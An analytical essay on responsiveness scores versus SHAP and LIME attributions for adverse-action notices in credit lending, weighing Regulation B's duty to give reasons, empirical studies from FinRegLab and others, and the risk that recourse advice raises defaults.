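The original method covers changes to one feature at a time and assumes that downstream effects are certain. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025) removed both restrictions in *Responsiveness Verification*. In their version, the user specifies which combinations of changes are possible and how likely each downstream effect is. Responsiveness is then the probability that a random allowed change, together with its random effects, leads to the target prediction.

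They defend uniform sampling by arguing that people may not know in advance which changes will expose a failure. This is a good reason to sample widely when testing a model for safety, but a weaker reason to rank an applicant's options by the resulting share.

The paper also replaces informal judgments about low scores with a hypothesis test. The user picks a threshold, such as 1%. The test assumes that responsiveness is at least that high, and rejects this assumption only if so few sampled points succeed that it is implausible. With a 1% threshold, limiting the risk of a false alarm to 5% takes at least 299 points, even if none succeeds. In a trial on the German credit data with a 10% threshold, a sample of 30 points detected 88.0% of the unresponsive predictions, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

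A prediction can fall below the threshold even when the person has recourse. For example, if someone can change seven yes-or-no features and must change all of them to get a different prediction, only one of the 128 combinations works. That is less than 1%, so the test could flag the prediction as fixed.

Users may also disagree about the constraints. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues recommend repeating the test under every plausible set. If a prediction is unresponsive under all of them, the disagreement doesn't affect the conclusion. If the result varies, users have to agree on the constraints before drawing a conclusion. A related analysis relaxes one constraint at a time to find out which ones keep the prediction from changing.

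The team applied these tests to the prediction of reoffending. Lawless and colleagues had already used ReVer to show that Pennsylvania's sentencing risk score could not rate any male defendant under 21 as low risk, even one with no criminal history. They established this from the scoring rules, without any data on defendants.

For their own test, Cheon, Stewart and colleagues trained models on US Department of Justice records of 29,400 defendants from New York State. They allowed prior arrests to fall to zero and program participation to increase, but held demographic and sentence-related features fixed. Defendants cannot erase their arrests, so the test measures whether a clean record would have made any difference.

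They report that 17.3% of the defendants predicted to reoffend had fixed predictions, meaning that responsiveness tested below 1%. But they also count 5,084 people with fixed predictions, which is 17.3% of all 29,400 defendants. The percentage may therefore refer to everyone in the data, in which case the share among those predicted to reoffend would be higher. Relaxing the constraints on age at release and on whether the defendant was a drug abuser increased responsiveness the most, which suggests that these features largely caused the fixed predictions.

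The paper also applies the method to bots that evade detection, language models' compliance with reworded harmful requests, and a British score for allocating liver transplants.

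## Whether responsiveness scores could be used in real notices

Cheon and colleagues write that lenders can readily use responsiveness scores in place of SHAP and LIME. What each applicant received would then depend on what could reverse the denial. With logistic regression on the FICO data, the proposal would divide the people denied as follows:

| Applicant's situation | What the lender would do | Share of people denied |
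|---|---|---|
| One change is enough | List up to four responsive features | 41.0% |
| Only several changes together would work | Warn the applicant not to treat the features as independent | 36.8% |
| Fixed prediction | Withhold the explanation and alert developers or regulators | 22.2% |

Only about four in ten would get a list of reasons.

### The duty to give reasons

Regulation B requires lenders to give reasons even to people who cannot change the outcome. A lender would break the rule if it withheld the reasons because a prediction was fixed, or if it sent only a warning. It also could not leave a principal reason off the list just because the feature was unresponsive.

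The meaning of "principal reason" is open to some argument. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, note that neither the statutes nor the regulation defines the term well. They quote the Act's legislative history, in which lawmakers expected rejected applicants to "learn where and how their credit status is deficient". That goal seems to favor reasons people can use.

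A lender might therefore argue that responsiveness scores are another acceptable way to pick the reasons. But any alternative method has to give results "substantially similar" to a comparison with average applicants, as SHAP does on simple scorecards. Cheon and colleagues' evidence that SHAP lists and responsive features differ therefore weakens the legal case for replacing SHAP with responsiveness scores.

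Withholding explanations could also hide discrimination. If the lender gave no explanation to the 62-year-old whom the model denies no matter how much she saves, she would never learn that her age had affected the decision. Fixed predictions depend on features that people cannot change, including protected characteristics, so some of the most important explanations would be withheld.

An alert to regulators might make up for part of this, but Cheon and colleagues don't say which regulator would receive it or what the regulator would do with it. Alerting developers is more practical because they can search for fixed predictions before anyone is turned down, and they don't need a change in the law.

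A notice would fit the current rule better if it listed the principal reasons and, separately, changes that could lead to approval. Regulation B governs the first list and appears to leave lenders free to add the second. People with fixed predictions would still get their reasons, and a statement that the lender knows of no change that would alter the result under its current model.

### What attribution is good for

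A late payment recorded by mistake gets a responsiveness score of zero because nobody can choose to erase a late payment, but correcting the file might get the applicant approved. An attribution method would probably list the late payment, so the applicant could spot the mistake.

Responsiveness scores can also miss the reasons for a denial altogether. Suppose a lender rejects anyone with either a very low income or very high credit use, and an applicant has both. Fixing only one would still leave the applicant denied, so both features score zero, although each is a sufficient reason for the denial. SHAP would normally attribute part of the denial to each.

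Barocas and colleagues also argue on moral grounds that a person deserves to know which factors dominated a decision about her, whether or not she can act on them. They warn that a list of easy changes could hide that a decision depended largely on something like race, and mislead people into thinking the outcome had been under their control.

These arguments only help attribution if it finds the factors that mattered. Blattner and Spiess tested tools on 3,000 credit card applicants whose predicted risk of default was above the cutoff of 10%. They checked the four features that each tool named in two ways:

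- They looked for other applicants with nearly the same values on the four features. If those features explained the rejection, the model should have rejected most of these lookalikes too.
- They improved the four features and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They compared this with the effect of changing four random features, or four that were closely correlated with the ones named.

The SHAP tools that picked the largest positive scores did well on both tests. The study has no known correct explanations to compare against, so it can show that these tools beat the alternatives but not that they found the true causes of a rejection.

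Even the best tools often disagreed. When two of the best SHAP tools each listed four features for the same applicant and model, an average of 2.4 features matched for logistic regression and 1.8 for complex models. Grouping features with similar descriptions raised the average for complex models to about 2.3. Two lenders could therefore use the same model and good tools but still send the same person noticeably different reasons.

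Zest AI, which sells credit models to lenders and took part in the study, is much more confident. In *Model Explainability* (2025), it calls Shapley's mathematics "the only defensible way to explain how ML models make decisions". It rejects LIME because LIME explains an approximation of the model. It also rejects methods that test one variable at a time, because they cannot account for interactions between variables. Zest doesn't discuss responsiveness scores, but its second objection could apply to them, as the example of the applicant with low income and high credit use shows.

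Zest tests its own reasons for denial by replacing a rejected applicant's values with those of approved borrowers. Its example is Marie, who has a 58% predicted risk of default and whose main reason for denial is recent delinquencies. With an approved borrower's delinquency record, her predicted risk falls to 27% and delinquencies are no longer the top reason. If this happens consistently with other approved borrowers' records, Zest counts the reason as valid.

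That is sensible evidence about why the model scored Marie badly, but at a 10% cutoff she still would not get the loan. For one of its real models, Zest reports average score improvements of 15% to 53%, depending on the reason, but not how many denials these changes reversed. Its position also supports the product it sells, though the FinRegLab tests back its preference for SHAP over LIME.

### Separate tools for separate purposes

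Cheon and colleagues reply that many other purposes of explanations can be served in other ways. To address discrimination, they point to audits and to methods for training less discriminatory models.

The FinRegLab study supports them on this. Some explanation tools could identify the features behind a model's disparities between groups, but dropping a few of those features hardly improved fairness and made predictions significantly worse. Automated searches designed to take fairness into account from the start found much better models.

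The reply works less well for individuals. Auditors might find a pattern across thousands of decisions, but one applicant won't learn from an audit that her lender has the wrong payment history. Cheon and colleagues don't suggest another way to correct errors. Lenders may also have less reason to run audits now that the CFPB has ended liability for disparate impact under the Act.

If each purpose needs its own tool, it makes sense for notices to keep using attribution to identify the principal reasons and to add responsiveness scores for recourse.

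### How often the second list would be empty

Blattner and Spiess also asked companies for a feasible path to approval within a year for each rejected applicant, ideally with no more than four changes. They told the companies which features could change and how much they typically changed in 12 months. The averages across companies were:

| Model | Changes proposed per applicant | Applicants approved after the changes | Applicants whose path shared no feature with their reasons |
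|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 34% |
| Simple neural network | 7 | 66% | 25% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 37% |
| Complex neural network | 137 | 27% | 36% |

The last column is good evidence for having two lists, because for about a third of applicants, none of the features that best explained the denial were among those that could lead to approval.

The other columns are evidence against using a list of single changes. One tool got 98% of applicants past the XGBoost model, but it proposed an average of 235 changes per applicant. Across the four models, between 25% and 43% of the proposed changes were more extreme than any 12-month change in the data. When a model has hundreds of features, each one tends to have a small effect, so changing one feature may rarely be enough.

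Cheon and colleagues' data sets had only 23 to 43 features, and the limits they set allowed much larger changes than most people could make in a year. Responsive features may be scarcer in a large commercial model. On the other hand, the FinRegLab sample included people far above the cutoff, for whom no short list would have worked.

Blattner and Spiess suggest considering broader groups of related features. A lender could do this with responsiveness scores by treating all measures of card debt, for example, as a group that changes together. This would also match how people think about their finances better than a list of separate model inputs.

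### When naming the feature is not enough

A notice that only names a feature doesn't tell the applicant which way to change it or how far. Cheon and colleagues examined how much this matters in their second experiment, which kept income and credit use in the Give Me Some Credit dataset as ordinary numbers. They sampled 500 reachable points per changeable feature for each of the 23,459 people an XGBoost model denied. These figures come from the conference version.

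One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would approve them if they cut this to below 50.4%, or to between 65.1% and 67.7%. If they paid off their cards steadily, they would qualify briefly, stop qualifying, and then qualify again.

Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could get approval by changing their income only if they earned at least 581 less. A notice that listed "income" would lead this person to try to earn more, which would not get them approved.

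The team then counted how many lists named a feature that was responsive, monotonic and intuitive. A feature was monotonic if approval was certain once the feature had changed far enough, and intuitive if it worked in the direction most people would expect. Fewer than 7% of SHAP and LIME lists named at least one such feature, and no list consisted entirely of such features.

This figure may exaggerate the problem. The paper's table of limits allows credit use to rise to 50,708 times the credit limit. If the software sampled 500 points uniformly from that range, it would have only about a 1% chance of trying any value below 0.99, so it would miss almost everyone who could succeed by using less credit. The team must have found the narrow windows in its example in some other way or with tighter limits, but it's unclear which limits produced the main percentages.

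The model also ranked people in its training data much more accurately (0.937) than other people (0.830), on the same measure used for the FICO models. A narrow window of approval between 65.1% and 67.7% looks like the result of fitting noise.

Barocas and colleagues thought it unrealistic that anyone would allow a real credit model to reward lower income. Blattner and Spiess write that developers have to show an intuitive, defensible link between each feature and the risk of default. The experiment shows what can happen without such checks, but lenders that use them may have far fewer of these cases.

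### Adding instructions or constraining the model

A useful notice would have to state the direction and size of the change. "Reduce credit use from 99% to 50% or less" would be enough for the first applicant, provided nothing else got worse. People who need several changes would have to know which ones to make together. Cheon and colleagues suggest listing features that pass all three tests where possible, and adding thresholds where a feature is responsive but not monotonic.

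Extra wording would not make the advice to the second applicant usable. A lender is unlikely to tell people to earn less, and if that is the only change to income that works, the lender should fix the model. Constraining the model so that higher income never hurts an applicant would solve the problem for everyone.

Cheon and colleagues mention logistic regression as one way to get monotonic behavior, but they see an advantage in custom scores that don't interfere with model development. A middle option is to train XGBoost with monotonic constraints, as one company in the FinRegLab study did. Developers also need to constrain the direction of each feature's effect, because a logistic regression with a negative weight on income would be monotonic but still give higher scores to people for earning less.

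Using a simpler model didn't reduce accuracy on this data set, although Zest AI argues that simpler models are almost always significantly less accurate. Cheon and colleagues' logistic regression, trained on the version with yes-or-no features, scored 0.844 on new data, better than the 0.830 of the XGBoost model with the odd windows. A lender with hundreds of features could lose more accuracy by using a simpler model.

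Constraints of this kind only remove confusing directions and windows. Some people would still have fixed predictions or need to make several changes together. The best approach is probably to constrain the model first, then use responsiveness scores to identify who still has no simple way to succeed.

### From a feature to a decision about one's life

A single action can change several features in a model. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a lender considers income and length of employment. An applicant who takes a better-paid job raises their income but resets their length of employment, and may still miss the cutoff, while waiting for a raise would improve both. Responsiveness scores can account for this through downstream effects, but only if the lender knows about the link and includes it when computing the scores.

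Other problems are harder to account for in the scores. A person may want to change jobs for better health insurance, even if a lender prefers longer employment. The lender may retrain its model before the applicant has finished making the changes. Applicants may care about the interest rate as well as approval. A lender could calculate scores for approval at a particular rate, but it would have to choose the rate or ask the applicant.

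Barocas and colleagues see a dilemma in tailoring the list to each applicant's limits, because the lender would have to learn about people's health, families and plans to give them good advice. They also note that choosing what to disclose gives lenders power, which they could use for their own benefit. With responsiveness scores, some of this power would come from setting the constraints. A lender could keep a feature off the list by classing it as immutable, as Cheon and colleagues classed loan amount in the German data.

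Precise instructions may also be less helpful than they seem. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) asked people to act as career counselors for students who had failed to get an internship. Participants chose courses for each student to take before reapplying, with the goal of getting the student accepted as soon as possible. They knew the course timetable, but the system that generated the explanations had no access to it.

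Each experiment compared a ranked list of the three most important skills with a more detailed explanation. About 100 people took part in each one after exclusions:

| Alternative to the ranked list | Successful reapplications (alternative vs. list) | Semesters needed when the timetable conflicted with the advice (alternative vs. list) |
|---|---|---|
| One example of a successful application | 78.5% vs. 77.2% | 2.90 vs. 2.47 |
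| Bars showing each skill's importance | 81.0% vs. 79.2% | 2.62 vs. 2.52 |
| Two examples of successful applications | 88.1% vs. 72.3% | 2.95 vs. 2.36 |

Two examples significantly improved the success rate, while one did not, but people followed the two examples closely even when a different choice of courses would have been faster. About three quarters of participants preferred the more detailed explanation every time, so asking applicants which notice they prefer may not reveal which one helps them most.

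Upadhyay and colleagues did not test responsiveness scores. A list of responsive features might combine some advantages of both formats, since it offers several options that can each succeed and doesn't prescribe one plan. But their task also favored ranked lists, because students could improve every skill on them. Credit applicants may get a list headed by features they can't change, such as age and past late payments.

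Cheon and colleagues released a Python library for computing the scores, so a lender could try them. Their evidence comes entirely from simulations, in which nobody read a notice or reapplied for a loan. A trial that sent some applicants the usual reasons and others the same reasons plus a list of responsive features would show whether adding the list helps.

### If more people succeed

Lenders might worry that advice that helps applicants get approved will also increase defaults. In *Consequences of Recourse In Binary Classification*, Fokkema (2023) summarizes his work with Damien Garreau and Tim van Erven on this problem, *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (2023). Explanations that describe the smallest change needed for approval move many people just past the cutoff, where the model is least certain about who will repay. Predictions become less accurate and more borrowers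 default on average, even if nobody tries to cheat.

Under the FinRegLab cutoff of 10% predicted risk, approved applicants had an average predicted risk of about 3%. Suppose a lender has 900 borrowers with a 3% risk, then approves another 100 people who have lowered their risk to just under 10%. The expected number of defaults rises from 27 to about 37, and the average risk rises from 3% to about 3.7%.

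The extra borrowers need not cost the lender money if it set the cutoff at a level of risk where loans still pay for themselves. The bigger risk to the lender is changes that improve the prediction without improving the person's ability to repay. In Cheon and colleagues' example of an applicant with two responsive features, having multiple credit lines got a perfect score of 1. Opening another credit line might get the applicant approved, but it's hard to see why it would make that person a safer borrower.

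Fokkema found that a lender's best defense is to make approval harder, so that only people it would have accepted anyway can meet the new standard. Those people then have to make changes to get a loan they could previously have gotten right away. He thinks lenders should ask when such explanations benefit both sides before giving them, but he doesn't conclude that they should never give them.

A bare list of responsive features is less exposed to this problem than the explanations he studied, because it doesn't tell people where the cutoff is. Adding the thresholds applicants need would make the list more useful to them but also increase the lender's risk.
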